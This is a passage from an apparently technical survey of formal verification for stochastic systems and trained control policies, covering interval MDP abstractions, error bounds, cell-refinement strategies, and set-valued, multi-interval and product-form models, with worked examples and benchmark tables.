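| Method | Rate per metre of cell width | Cells for a limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Abate and colleagues | 16.3 | 4,900 |
| Soudjani and Abate | about 3.6 | 1,100 |
| Interval model, by the limit kδ | 1.8 | 540 |

In the first two rows, the limit of 0.1 applies to the error in each direction, so the range around the computed value can be up to 0.2 wide. In the last row, the limit applies to the whole gap.

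Local errors also show which cells to split. The software *StocHy* (2019) can build either a uniform grid with an error bound or a grid that it refines where the local error is largest. In *Approximate Abstractions of Discrete-Time Controlled Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, D'Innocenzo, Abate and Di Benedetto calculate explicit errors over time for systems with control inputs. They interpret their abstraction as a controlled Markov set-chain, whose transition probabilities lie in a set, much as in an interval model.

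Error terms like these are still in use. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) prove that the safety probability of a controller designed on a grid drops by at most k · K · h on the real system. In one of their experiments, a vehicle moves for 15 steps in a 10-by-10 square, with position noise of variance 0.025 and square cells of width 0.2. The formula gives a bound of about 10,000 on the loss, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't drop by more than 1. To bring the bound down to 0.1, the grid would need more than 10 trillion cells. Schmid and colleagues instead estimated the safety of their controllers from 1,000 simulated runs.

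*Approximate bisimulation* measures the error as a distance between states. The analyst pairs each real run with a run of the abstraction and shows that the two stay within a distance e of each other, except with probability at most γ per step. The probability that the real system fails within k steps is then at most the probability that the abstraction comes within e of the unsafe set in those steps, plus kγ.

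This works well when the policy brings nearby states closer together. Suppose a copy of the drone experiences the same gusts but rounds its position to the centre of its cell after every step. Each rounding adds at most h/2 to the distance between the two drones, and the policy reduces that distance by a tenth at each step. The drones therefore never get more than 5h apart, however long they fly, so γ is 0. With h = 0.01, the probability that the copy goes above 0.95 is an upper bound on the probability that the real drone goes above 1.

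The pull towards the centre also limits the error an interval model makes by forgetting where the drone is within its cell. An adversary that moved the drone to the top of its cell before every step could shift it by at most 10h in total. In the example with x′ = x + 0.1, nothing reduces the shift, so it can grow with every step. *Temporal logic control of general Markov decision processes by approximate policy refinement* (Haesaert, Soudjani and Abate) presents a less conservative way to grid the state space of linear systems.

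### Why an interval model is usually tighter than a separate error term

Gracia and Lahijanian note in *Beyond Interval MDPs* that guarantees become conservative when the analyst propagates the error separately from the model and combines the two afterwards. An interval model instead includes the error in its transitions.

For the drone, with two steps and cells of width 0.2, the formula of Abate and colleagues gives an error of ±6.5, and the local version by Soudjani and Abate gives at least ±1.4. Both errors are too large to be useful, since a probability lies between 0 and 1. The interval model gives a gap of 0.061 from the cell [0.4, 0.6].

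The separate error term adds the same amount to the bound whether or not the uncertainty about the next state affects safety. The interval model instead multiplies each successor's probability by that successor's failure probability. Much of the drone's uncertainty is about whether it lands between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8. With one step left, the upper bounds on the probability of failure from these two cells are 0.0007 and 0.08, so even a large shift of probability between them changes the result only slightly.

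With exact transition intervals, the interval model also has a guaranteed advantage. The transition density differs by at most slope × h between two states in a cell, so the widths of the intervals for all safe target cells add up to at most K · h, and δ is therefore at most K · h too. The gap after k steps is then at most k · K · h, whereas an error of k · K · h in each direction gives a range up to twice as wide.

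Even if each interval is as narrow as possible for the given pieces of noise, the intervals can allow behaviour that the system can't show. In the earlier example with uniform noise in five pieces, the adversary can give two of the cells a total probability of 0, although the real system lands in one or the other with probability at least one fifth.

The advantage also depends on how the analyst builds the intervals. Some methods that build them from reachable sets give bounds that never converge to the true probability. The error term of Abate and colleagues shrinks in proportion to the cell size when the density meets their conditions, so an ordinary chain with this error term can give a tighter range if the grid is fine enough.

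### When the gap goes to zero

With exact transition intervals, the gap goes to zero as the cells shrink if:

- the horizon k is fixed and the safe set is bounded;
- the next state has a bounded probability density, and its slope with respect to the present state is bounded as well;
- the cells line up with the unsafe set, or the boundary of the unsafe set has zero volume, so that the probability of landing in a mixed cell vanishes.

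Under these conditions, δ and β go to zero, and the gap is at most k(δ + β), except when the start is in a mixed cell, where the upper bound stays at 1. If the policy jumps from one action to another, the density usually jumps too, so the cell edges have to follow the policy's decision boundary. The intervals need not be exact, as long as their total width over all successors also shrinks to zero.

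In *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, Gracia and Lahijanian prove convergence under a different condition, which uses the *Wasserstein distance* instead of total variation. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If one distribution puts all its probability on a cell and another puts all its probability on a cell 0.01 away, their total variation distance is 1 but their Wasserstein distance is 0.01. The Wasserstein distance is often more relevant because neighbouring cells tend to have similar failure probabilities.

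The gap vanishes if the largest Wasserstein distance between feasible distributions goes to zero. The proof adds up the one-step errors over the horizon and assumes a bounded safe set, bounded noise, a bounded transition density, and Lipschitz continuous dynamics. It leaves open whether the condition is also necessary.

The system x′ = x + 0.1 has no transition density, because each state has only one possible successor. For a horizon of 10 steps, the gap between the upper and lower bounds stays at 1 however small the cells are, unless they line up with the movement. A trajectory that starts at 0 becomes unsafe at step 10, while one that starts just below 0 takes 11 steps, so even a tiny error in position can change the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 10 steps from 1 to 0.

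Finer cells can also make the bounds worse if the intervals come from a fixed amount of data. Splitting the successors makes each one less likely, but the Hoeffding half-width does not shrink, so δ can rise to 1, as it does in the earlier example with 100 successors.

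## Narrowing the bounds by splitting cells

Halving every cell along every axis multiplies their number by 2ⁿ in n dimensions, so analysts usually split only the cells that seem to cause the gap. This selective splitting, or *refinement*, runs as a loop:

1. Solve the model for the upper and lower bounds at the start cells.
2. Stop if the bounds settle the question or the time has run out.
3. Score every cell by how much a split is likely to help.
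4. Cut the cells with the highest scores in two.
5. Compute the new transition intervals and return to step 1.

Splitting a cell changes only part of the model. On a grid with N cells, halving one cell requires about 2N new intervals for moves out of the two halves and another 2N for moves into them. With 10,000 cells, that is about 40,000 intervals, compared with 100 million in the full table. The program in *Abstraction-based Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) reduces the work further by storing which cells each cell can reach, so that after a split it inspects only those cells and their parts.

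Published methods differ mainly in how they score cells. Some measure how much behaviour varies within a cell, which doesn't require solving the model. Others estimate how much the cell adds to the gap between the bounds at the start.

### Splitting where the policy varies

Bacci and Parker refine while they build the model, before they have computed any bound. Their score for a piece cⱼ of a cell is its *maximum probability spread*:

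spread(cⱼ) = max [π_U(cⱼ, a) − π_L(cⱼ, a)],

where the maximum runs over the actions a. They keep cutting until the spread of every piece is below a threshold φ. If the network brakes with probability between 0.2 and 0.6 in a piece, the spread is 0.4, so φ = 0.33 requires a cut and φ = 0.5 does not.

Computing the exact spread requires solving mixed-integer programmes, so they first evaluate the network at 1,000 random points in the piece. If the probabilities at these points already differ too much, they cut the piece at once. Otherwise they compute the exact spread and use it to decide whether to cut. Sampling can't make the result unsound, because the sampled range is never wider than the true one and the final intervals come from the exact calculation. Sampling saves at most about half of the exact checks, because dividing a cell into m pieces takes m − 1 cuts and each of the m final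 pieces still needs an exact check.

To place the cut, the program takes the action with the widest spread. For each direction of the template, it sorts the m sampled points along that direction and tries every possible position for the cut. It gives the points before the cut the label Yᵢ = 1 and the points after it the label Yᵢ = 0, and computes the *binary cross-entropy*

H = −(1/m) Σ [Yᵢ · log pᵢ + (1 − Yᵢ) · log(1 − pᵢ)],

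where pᵢ is the action's probability at point i. H is small if the action is likely before the cut and unlikely after it. The program uses the direction and position with the smallest H.

Suppose a piece has only four sampled points. Their braking probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 in order of increasing gap between the cars, and 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1 in order of increasing speed.

| Sorted by | H, cut after point 1 | H, cut after point 2 | H, cut after point 3 |
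|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Speed | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.41 |

The best cut is by gap, after the second point. It reduces the sampled spread from 0.8 to 0.1 on one side and 0.2 on the other.

This rule works poorly when all the probabilities are on the same side of one half. Label 1 fits better than label 0 wherever pᵢ is above 0.5. If the braking probability falls steadily from 0.95 to 0.55 across a piece, label 1 fits better at every point, and the best position for the cut is at the far end, where it separates nothing. Bacci and Parker give more weight to points with unusual probabilities, but weights don't change which label fits better at a point. Their minimum slice size helps by keeping every cut some distance from the edges. It also prevents very thin slices, which would multiply the number of pieces.

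### What the experiments show

Bacci and Parker trained their policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The networks had two hidden layers, with 32 units each for the bouncing ball and 64 for the cruise controller and the pendulum. Every calculation ran on a four-core PC with a three-hour limit.

The table gives their results for the cruise controller over 7 steps. "Merging" means reusing existing cells for successor regions, and "adjusted" cells have slopes that follow the policy's decision boundary.

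| Cells | φ | Merging | Polyhedra | Minutes | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.5 | no | 3,981 | 64 | 0.17 |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | no | 11,334 | 176 | 0.040 |
| Octagons | 0.5 | no | 2,662 | 52 | 0.12 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | no | 7,609 | 152 | 0.031 |
| Adjusted | 0.5 | no | 2,809 | 48 | 0.16 |
| Adjusted | 0.33 | no | 6,710 | 113 | 0.038 |
| Rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 593 | 29 | 0.62 |
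| Rectangles | 0.33 | yes | 1,522 | 85 | 0.084 |
| Octagons | 0.5 | yes | 801 | 30 | 0.12 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | yes | 1,415 | 60 | 0.078 |
| Adjusted | 0.5 | yes | 1,102 | 34 | 0.53 |
| Adjusted | 0.33 | yes | 2,440 | 70 | 0.47 |

Lowering φ tightened the bound in every configuration. For rectangles without merging, the bound fell to about a quarter while the running time almost tripled, to 176 minutes. This was close to the time limit, so a much smaller φ was not feasible.

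Octagons gave smaller bounds than rectangles at the same φ, and without merging they were also faster. Their advantage is clearest when running times are similar. Octagons with merging and φ = 0.33 gave a bound of 0.078 in 60 minutes, while rectangles without merging and φ = 0.5 gave a bound of 0.17 in 64 minutes.

Without merging, cells with adjusted slopes were the fastest at both values of φ, and their bounds lay between those of octagons and rectangles. These results are more favourable than Bacci and Parker's conclusion that the adjusted slopes improved neither time nor precision. With merging, the adjusted cells did badly. At φ = 0.33, their bound was 0.47, against 0.084 for rectangles. Bacci and Parker suspect that these cells cover large areas and end up overlapping the unsafe set.

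In the bouncing-ball problem, the policy decides when to hit a ball with a paddle, and a run fails if the ball stops bouncing. The results below are for 20 steps, φ = 0.1 and the larger of two start regions.

| Cells | Merging | Polyhedra | Minutes | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | yes | 1,727 | 30 | 0.63 |
| Rectangles | no | 18,890 | 91 | 0.006 |
| Octagons | yes | 2,489 | 33 | 0 |
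| Octagons | no | 13,437 | 111 | 0 |

A bound of 0 proves that the policy never fails within 20 steps from any of these starts, so the 0.63 came entirely from the abstraction, even though φ was lower than in the other problems. The spread measures only how much the policy varies, so a very large piece can meet the threshold if the network behaves almost identically throughout it, even if the piece contains both safe and unsafe states.

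For the pendulum, using rectangles and φ = 0.5 gave a bound of 0.057 over 6 steps, with or without merging. Merging reduced the number of polyhedra from 5,436 to 1,494, but the calculation took 71 minutes instead of 69. Bacci and Parker nevertheless credit merging with reducing the running time. Smaller values of φ and other cell shapes exceeded the three-hour limit.

### Local scores for grids

Soudjani and Abate (2013) score each grid cell by its local error, k · Kᵢ · hᵢ, from their error bound. One version of their algorithm repeatedly splits the cell with the largest error, to keep the grid small. Another splits all cells above the permitted error at once, which is faster but can create more cells. On randomly generated linear systems with two to four variables, the adaptive grid always needed fewer cells than a uniform grid with the same error limit.

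Halving a cell along its longest side reduces its diameter to at most √(1 − 3/(4n)) of its previous value in n dimensions. In four dimensions this factor is 0.90, and a cubic cell must be split into 16 cells to halve the diameter. If one axis is in metres and another in metres per second, which side is longest depends on the units, so it makes sense to rescale the axes first. *StocHy* applies the all-at-once rule to interval MDPs.

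None of these scores includes the probability that the system visits the cell.

### When the widest cell hardly matters

Suppose a run starts in a cell whose transition probabilities are known exactly. It moves to cell R with probability 0.001 and to cell F with probability 0.2, and otherwise stays safe forever. From R, it fails at the next step with a probability in [0.05, 0.95], and from F with a probability in [0.1, 0.2]. If it does not fail then, it stays safe forever. The acceptable failure probability over two steps is 0.04.

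A rule based on spread splits R, whose interval is nine times as wide. Suppose each split divides the cell's failure interval at its midpoint and the two halves are equally likely.

| | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.02005 | 0.04095 | 0.02090 |
| R split | 0.02028 | 0.04073 | 0.02045 |
| F split | 0.02505 | 0.03595 | 0.01090 |

Splitting F once proves that the system meets the requirement, but splitting only R never can, because F still adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the upper bound and R adds at least 0.00005.

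### How much each cell adds to the gap

The gap at the start can be divided exactly among the cells. For a cell c with j steps left, let q_U be the distribution that gives the upper bound and q_L the one that gives the lower bound. Define the cell's *local loss* as

e(c, j) = Σ q_U(c′) · L(c′, j − 1) − Σ q_L(c′) · L(c′, j − 1).

It is never negative, because q_L minimizes this kind of sum, and it is 0 if the cell has only one feasible distribution. Adding and subtracting the first sum gives

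U(c, j) − L(c, j) = e(c, j) + Σ q_U(c′) · [U(c′, j − 1) − L(c′, j − 1)].

So the gap at c is its local loss plus the average gap at its successors. Applying the same equation to the successors, and then to theirs, yields

gap at the start = Σ v(c, t) · e(c, k − t).

Here v(c, t) is the probability that the run is in c after t steps if the adversary always picks q_U, and the sum is over all cells and all t from 0 to k − 1. A cell with both safe and unsafe states instead contributes v(c, t) · [1 − L(c, k − t)] for t from 0 to k, and the run ends when it reaches such a cell.

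In the two-cell model solved earlier, the gap from s₁ over three steps is 0.373. s₁ contributes 0.217 of this and s₂ contributes 0.156. s₁ contributes more, even though the local loss of s₂ is about twice as large, because the run starts in s₁ and spends more time there.

Computing these contributions takes one forward pass through the model, using the distributions that robust value iteration has already found. The contributions show where the gap comes from, but splitting a cell may remove only a small part of its contribution.

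### Published gap-driven rules

Dutreix and Coogan published a similar rule in *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems*. They treat requirements without a step limit and look at the start cells whose bounds lie on both sides of the acceptable probability. From each of these undecided cells, the program follows the possible paths until a path becomes too unlikely or reaches a region that needs no refinement. Every cell along the way receives

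(probability of the path so far) × (upper bound − lower bound at the cell).

The program adds up these amounts over all paths, then halves every cell that scores more than a tenth of the highest score.

This score uses a cell's entire gap, including the part that comes from its successors. In the example with R and F, the start cell would score 0.0209, F would score 0.02 and R would score 0.0009. Splitting by this score would correctly leave R unsplit, but it would also split the start cell, which is unnecessary because that cell's transition probabilities are already exact. Using the local loss avoids this.

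Dutreix and Coogan tested their rule on a nonlinear system with two state variables. It reduced the undecided share of the state space below the 13 per cent target in 1 hour 56 minutes, using 3,531 cells. Their earlier method, which split all undecided cells, still left 21 per cent undecided after 2 hours 58 minutes. A second requirement for the same system led to a very different grid, so a grid based only on the dynamics would probably have put many cells in the wrong places.

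A newer method groups states by why they meet or violate a requirement. In *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026) apply it to finite models whose states are combinations of variables, such as a taxi's position and battery level. Concentrating on states that nearly met the requirement usually gave the best groupings. The method must first analyse the whole original model, so it is unsuitable for continuous systems as it stands. However, groupings found on a small version of a model often worked on larger versions.

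Bacci and Parker suggest using lower bounds to guide refinement in future work. One could build their model with a large φ, calculate each cell's contribution, and use a smaller φ only where it is high.

### When a split loosens the bounds

More cells don't always give better bounds. For the drone in the corridor, the highest probability of starting a step in the cell [0.4, 0.6] and ending it there is 0.383. If we halve the target cell but keep the source cell whole, the highest probabilities are 0.1974 for ending in [0.4, 0.5] and 0.1972 for ending in [0.5, 0.6]. The adversary can now assign the two halves a total of 0.3946, which is more than is possible from any single position, because the model allows both maxima at once even though they occur at different positions in the source cell.

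D'Argenio, Hartmanns and Petri (2026), in *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)*, found a related problem in models with random timers. They divide each timer's range into intervals, and in one example the result goes from 1/2 to 3/4 as the intervals get narrower, so the error does not fall steadily. They suspect that the error would fall steadily if refinement never removed an old boundary. Keeping old boundaries is not enough for grid cells, since halving the drone's target keeps all the old edges.

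A simple remedy is to keep the old bounds. The upper bound of the original cell holds for every state in it, and therefore for both halves. After each sweep, the program can keep the smaller of a half's new upper bound and the old one for the same number of steps. For lower bounds, it keeps the larger. The results then never get worse, but the program must store one value per cell and step.

### When to stop

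Gracia and Lahijanian stop splitting cells when the largest gap between the bounds over all states is at most a chosen ε. This can waste a lot of work when the question is only whether a trained policy meets a requirement. If the acceptable failure probability is 0.04 and some start cell has bounds of 0.5 and 0.7, the policy has already failed the requirement, and narrowing the gap won't change the answer.

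Further splitting cannot bring the worst-case upper bound below the largest lower bound over the start cells. If the upper bound is 0.031 and the largest lower bound is 0.028, the upper bound can fall by at most 0.003.

It is also worth halving a few high-scoring cells as a test and comparing the total width of their transition intervals before and after. For the drone, the limit on the variation within a cell halves with the cell. If the widths barely change, the size of the cell is not the main problem:

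- The intervals may come from too few samples. The analyst then needs more data or a tighter statistical method.
- A deterministic policy may switch actions inside the cell. Only a cut along the decision boundary helps then, and without a minimum slice size a rule based on φ could go on splitting forever.
- The intervals may come from reachable sets that are much larger than the real ones. A more precise enclosure will then help more than another split.

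The contributions also show whether selective splitting still makes sense. Splitting takes little computation if a tenth of the cells cause most of the gap, but when the gap is spread evenly over the grid, reducing it requires finer cells everywhere.

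## Narrowing the bounds by constraining groups of successor cells

Some of the gap between the bounds comes from the intervals themselves, and splitting cells may never remove it. Each interval limits the probability of a single successor cell, but the analyst often knows something about several cells together, for instance that a certain gust always carries a drone into one of two neighbouring cells.

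Suppose the noise has two possible outcomes with probability 0.5 each. From a given cell, one outcome leads to A or B, depending on the exact state, and the other leads to C or D. The failure probabilities from A, B, C and D are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1. The transition probability to each of the four successors has the interval [0, 0.5], because the outcome that can lead to that successor may lead to the other cell in its pair instead.

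| | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95 |
| Groups {A, B} and {C, D} with probability 0.5 each | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.60 |

To reach 0.95, the adversary puts all the probability on C and D, as if the outcome that leads to A or B never happened, which isn't true of any real state. If the model keeps the group constraints, the gap falls from 0.80 to 0.10. The remaining gap comes from the unknown position inside the cell, and smaller cells can reduce it.

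### When smaller cells do not help

In *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, Gracia and Lahijanian prove that this loss can persist no matter how fine the grid is. Their theorem applies to intervals built from noise pieces and reachable sets on a uniform grid, for dynamics that are not *contractive*, meaning that one step can carry some set of states to a larger set.

In the counterexample, the problem is to find the probability of reaching a goal region, which the grid divides into cells, in a single step. Half of the noise values move every state in the start cell into the goal, and the other half move none of them there, so the true probability is 0.5. The dynamics stretch the start cell, so every reachable set overlaps at least two grid cells.

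- No reachable set fits inside a single cell, so every lower probability is 0.
- Each noise piece that leads to the goal adds its probability to the upper ends of at least two goal cells. These upper ends therefore sum to at least 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the adversary can put all the probability in the goal.
- The same count applies outside the goal, so the adversary can also put all the probability there.

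The bounds are 0 and 1. Halving the cells and the noise pieces does not change the bounds, because each reachable set still overlaps at least two cells.

If the true probability of landing in a region is p and every reachable set touches m cells, the interval model gives a lower bound of max(0, 1 − m(1 − p)) and an upper bound of min(1, m · p). In four dimensions, a reachable box that is longer than a cell along every axis touches at least 16 cells, so a true probability of 0.01 can produce an upper bound of 0.16.

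Modellers often treat the goal or the unsafe set as one large cell, which removes the error in this one-step example. Gracia and Lahijanian sketch how the error returns over several steps, because the cells from which the system can still reach the goal remain separate.

The drone in the corridor shows that mild contraction is not enough to avoid the problem either. Its policy shrinks a cell by a tenth at each step. Even with extremely fine noise pieces, the reachable set fits inside one target cell for only about a tenth of the noise values and overlaps two cells for the rest. On a fine grid, the adversary can therefore scale the probability of any safe region by a factor between 0.1 and 1.9, as long as the total stays at 1. From x = 0.5, the true probability of failing within two steps is 0.015. With the unsafe set as a single cell, the bounds approach 0.0045 and 0.026 as the grid gets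 finer, while intervals from the exact Gaussian formula converge to 0.015.

Gracia and Lahijanian draw this conclusion only for this way of building the intervals, not for interval models in general. Their proof constructs one system and one requirement for which the method fails, so the bounds for another requirement may still converge. They expect the same failure on non-uniform grids, where reachable sets also cross cell edges, but have not proved it.

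### Set-valued MDPs

A *set-valued MDP* moves to a group of states with a known probability, after which the adversary picks the state inside the group. In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian use this model as an abstraction of continuous systems. They divide the noise into pieces, where piece j has probability Pⱼ. For a cell c, the group G(c, j) contains every cell that the system can enter from c when the noise is in piece j. With a fixed policy, the update for the upper bound is

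U(c, k) = Σ Pⱼ · max U(c′, k − 1),

where the sum runs over the noise pieces and each maximum runs over the cells c′ in G(c, j). The lower bound uses a minimum instead, along with its own rule for marking unsafe cells. The program only searches each group for its largest or smallest value, so it needs neither a linear programme nor a sorted list.

The upper bound is sound. From any real state in c, the noise falls in piece j with probability Pⱼ, and the next state then lies in some cell of G(c, j). That cell depends on the exact state and noise value, so it may still be random once j is known. But the average failure probability over the group can't exceed the largest bound in it. The upper bound remains sound if the groups are larger than necessary.

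(The printed definition in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* admits a cell to a group only if the cell's representative point lies in the reachable set. A program should follow *Beyond Interval MDPs* and include every cell that the set touches, or it may miss real successors.)

The bounds of this model converge because its ambiguity vanishes. Any two feasible distributions assign the same probability to each group and differ only in how they spread it within the group. Turning one distribution into the other therefore moves probability no farther than the width of the largest group. If the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, that width shrinks in proportion to the cells and noise pieces, and so does the Wasserstein distance between the distributions. With separate intervals, the adversary can move probability from A to D, and the distance between A and D need not shrink.

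As mentioned earlier, the gap between the bounds then vanishes too. Gracia and Lahijanian prove this as follows:

1. With a fixed number of steps left, the true probability of meeting the requirement changes continuously with the state, except where the state enters or leaves a region that the requirement mentions, such as the unsafe set.
2. Moving the next state a short distance therefore hardly changes the expected value, unless the state is close to such an edge.
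3. The next state has a bounded probability density, so it is unlikely to land in a thin strip around an edge.
4. The error of one update thus goes to zero for all starting states at the same rate, and so does the total over k updates.

The first test of the theory was a one-dimensional heating problem. The controller had to bring the temperature to between 20.75 and 21.25 degrees within 20 steps without leaving the range from 19 to 22. With the set-valued model, the largest gap fell to within 2 per cent after eight refinements, when the grid had 1,280 cells and 256 noise pieces. The interval model's gap did not improve. In a second test, a cart had to reach a charging station within 60 steps, and the interval model's bounds were practically 0 and 1 over much of the state space.

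Interval bounds don't always stop improving this early. In a two-dimensional vehicle problem in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, the interval model's average gap fell from 0.156 with 901 cells to 0.048 with 5,626. The set-valued model reached a gap of 0.033 with only 2,026 cells. It needed about 2 minutes and 43 megabytes, compared with 19 minutes and 577 megabytes for the interval model's best result.

### Multi-interval MDPs

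A *multi-interval MDP* keeps the intervals for single cells and adds intervals that limit the total probability of groups of cells. Gracia and Lahijanian introduced the model in the same paper. The analyst can choose any groups, including overlapping ones. The noise-piece formulas for single cells also give the ends of a group's interval, with the whole group as the target. In the opening example, assigning the interval [0.5, 0.5] to both {A, B} and {C, D} gives the same bounds as the set-valued model.

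When groups overlap, some of the loss can remain. Suppose the noise has five pieces, each with probability 0.2, where the fourth leads to cell 4 or 5 and the fifth leads to cell 5 or 6. The model requires a probability of at least 0.2 on {4, 5} and at least 0.2 on {5, 6}. An adversary can meet both requirements by putting 0.2 on cell 5 and nothing on cells 4 and 6. In reality, the two pieces together put at least 0.4 on the three cells, and the set-valued model enforces this.

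Adding an interval for the group {4, 5, 6} would fix this case. Adding one for every possible group would make the multi-interval model equivalent to the set-valued model, but 20 successor cells have more than a million groups. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same cells and noise pieces, the set-valued bounds are never looser than the multi-interval bounds, whichever groups the analyst picks.

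The additional constraints also make the model slower to solve, because the ordering method no longer works and each update needs a linear programme, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of successors. An earlier *two-layer* model avoids this by allowing only groups that do not overlap, which a fast special algorithm can handle. But these fixed groups often don't match the reachable sets. With the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, for example, the adversary can give cells 4 and 5 a total probability of 0, although the fourth noise piece always leads to one of them.

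### A comparison with a fixed controller

In one benchmark, *Beyond Interval MDPs* verifies a given controller instead of designing one. The controller, stored as a look-up table, heats several rooms and must keep them all within a temperature range for 15 steps. The results table shows the gap between the bounds, averaged over all safe cells, and the time and memory used for four rooms.

| Model | Gap, 2 rooms | Gap, 3 rooms | Gap, 4 rooms | Minutes, 4 rooms | Gigabytes, 4 rooms |
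|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0.031 | 0.066 | 0.150 | 1.9 | 0.20 |
| Two-layer | 0.030 | 0.065 | 0.150 | 3.3 | 0.21 |
| Multi-interval | 0.016 | 0.039 | 0.102 | 149 | 0.83 |
| Set-valued | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.021 | 7.4 | 0.54 |

For four rooms, the upper bound on the failure probability averaged 0.143 over 100 randomly chosen cells with the interval model and 0.025 with the set-valued model. Simulated runs almost always stayed safe, so nearly all of the 0.143 came from the abstraction. An analyst with a limit of 5 per cent would have rejected a typical cell using the interval model and accepted it using the set-valued model.

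The memory needed for the set-valued model grows quickly with the dimension. For each cell and noise piece, the program stores a list of the cells in the group, though it needs to store the probabilities Pⱼ only once. This benchmark used four noise intervals per room and a single extra piece for all noise outside them, giving 17 pieces for two rooms and 257 for four. The groups also grow, because a reachable set overlaps more neighbours in higher dimensions.

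The number of noise pieces also affects accuracy. In a three-dimensional vehicle problem with about 27,000 cells, going from 37 to 101 pieces reduced the average gap from 0.558 to 0.260 for the set-valued model and from 0.885 to 0.497 for the interval model. Computing the bounds and the controller with 101 pieces took 24 minutes for the set-valued model and 7 minutes for the interval model. The multi-interval model exceeded the six-hour limit even with 65 pieces.

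All the programs ran in MATLAB on a single thread, so the running times are useful mainly for comparing the models with one another. Optimized software existed only for interval models.

### Product-form intervals

If the noise acts independently on each coordinate, the model can use separate intervals for each coordinate instead of constraints on groups of successor cells, as in the product-form model of Mathiesen and colleagues.

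Suppose that the next state has two coordinates, each of which is independently high with a probability in [0.4, 0.6], and that the system fails if exactly one of them is high. Multiplying the ends of the intervals gives each of the four combinations the interval [0.16, 0.36]. An ordinary interval model with these intervals bounds the failure probability between 0.32 and 0.68. But if p and q are the probabilities that the two coordinates are high, the failure probability is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which lies between 0.48 and 0.52.

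Finding the exact range is hard in general, because the objective multiplies the unknown probabilities of different coordinates. Mathiesen and colleagues call solving it exactly and efficiently an open problem, and compute a sound approximation by treating one coordinate at a time:

1. For every combination of the other coordinates, apply the ordering method to the last coordinate's intervals.
2. Use the result as the value of that combination.
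3. Repeat with the next coordinate until none is left.

In the example, the adversary can now choose the distribution of the second coordinate after seeing the first. If the first is high, the adversary makes the second low with probability 0.6, and if the first is low, it makes the second high with probability 0.6. The upper bound is 0.60, and the lower bound is 0.40 by the same reasoning. These bounds are looser than the exact range but tighter than those of the ordinary interval model. Mathiesen and colleagues prove that bounds computed this way are never looser than bounds from multiplied intervals.

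The main benefit is lower memory use. With N cells and n axes divided into equally many parts, the model stores 2 · n · N^(1 + 1/n) numbers per action instead of 2 · N². The savings made it possible to verify the six- and seven-dimensional linear systems mentioned earlier, for which ordinary interval models would have needed terabytes. Neither system had control inputs, so the task was only verification, over ten steps.

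| | 6 dimensions | 7 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 262,144 | 2,097,152 |
| Time to build the model | 9 seconds | 66 seconds |
| Time to compute the bounds | 6 minutes | 3.9 hours |
| Average lower bound on staying safe | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| Average gap | 0.042 | 0.048 |

Solving the model now takes most of the running time. Each sweep still goes through every pair of cells, so its time grows as N², up to a logarithmic factor, much as it does for an ordinary interval model without zero entries.

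The product form saves less memory when most transitions are impossible, because programs skip those anyway. For the four-dimensional robot of Nazeri and colleagues, it reduces the number of intervals by a factor of 6,750, but measured memory use fell only about 24-fold, from 80 gigabytes to 3.4. Memory use fell about 15-fold for a three-dimensional vehicle and between 2.6- and 4.6-fold for the two-dimensional systems.

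Mathiesen and colleagues have not proved that their bounds converge, but the results look encouraging. In a car-parking problem over 100 steps, increasing the number of cells from 2,500 to 360,000 reduced the average gap from 0.020 to 0.0014 and raised memory use from 36 megabytes to 59 gigabytes. The non-convergence theorem does not apply because they calculate the intervals from Gaussian probabilities instead of reachable sets.

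The model needs noise that is independent across coordinates, at least after a change of coordinates. Nazeri and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary on a given grid, where the probability of landing in a cell must equal the product of the probabilities for its coordinates. When the noise doesn't meet this condition, Mathiesen and colleagues can use a mixture of Gaussian distributions, each with independent coordinates. They build one product-form model per component and put intervals on the components' weights. Such mixtures can approximate any noise distribution, but the bounds then hold for the mixture. Each extra component also increases memory use and running time.

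### Using these models for a trained policy

Most of these experiments involve designing a controller, so the update also includes a maximum over the available actions. Fixing the policy removes only this maximum. The non-convergence theorem still applies because it is stated for a single action. The proofs that one model is tighter than another also apply, because they compare the ambiguity sets or updates for each action separately.

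The two models are easier to compare when the policy is fixed. In the cartpole problem from the section on random environments, the product-form model had a larger average gap than the ordinary interval model, 0.76 against 0.72, presumably because each model led to a different controller. For the same policy and the same intervals for each coordinate, the product-form bounds can't be looser than the ordinary interval bounds.

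The published constructions hold the action constant within each cell, but a trained network's action usually varies from state to state. The reachable set for a cell and a noise piece must therefore cover every action the network takes in that cell, and linear relaxation helps keep this set small. The convergence result for set-valued models then requires the closed loop to be Lipschitz continuous. This holds for a ReLU network that outputs a continuous action if the system's dynamics are also Lipschitz continuous, but a network whose action changes sharply with the state produces wide groups of successor cells until the cells are very small.

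If the policy jumps between discrete actions, the closed loop is not Lipschitz continuous at the decision boundary. A cell on the boundary can then have one choice per action, as in an interval MDP, and each choice has its own groups of successor cells.

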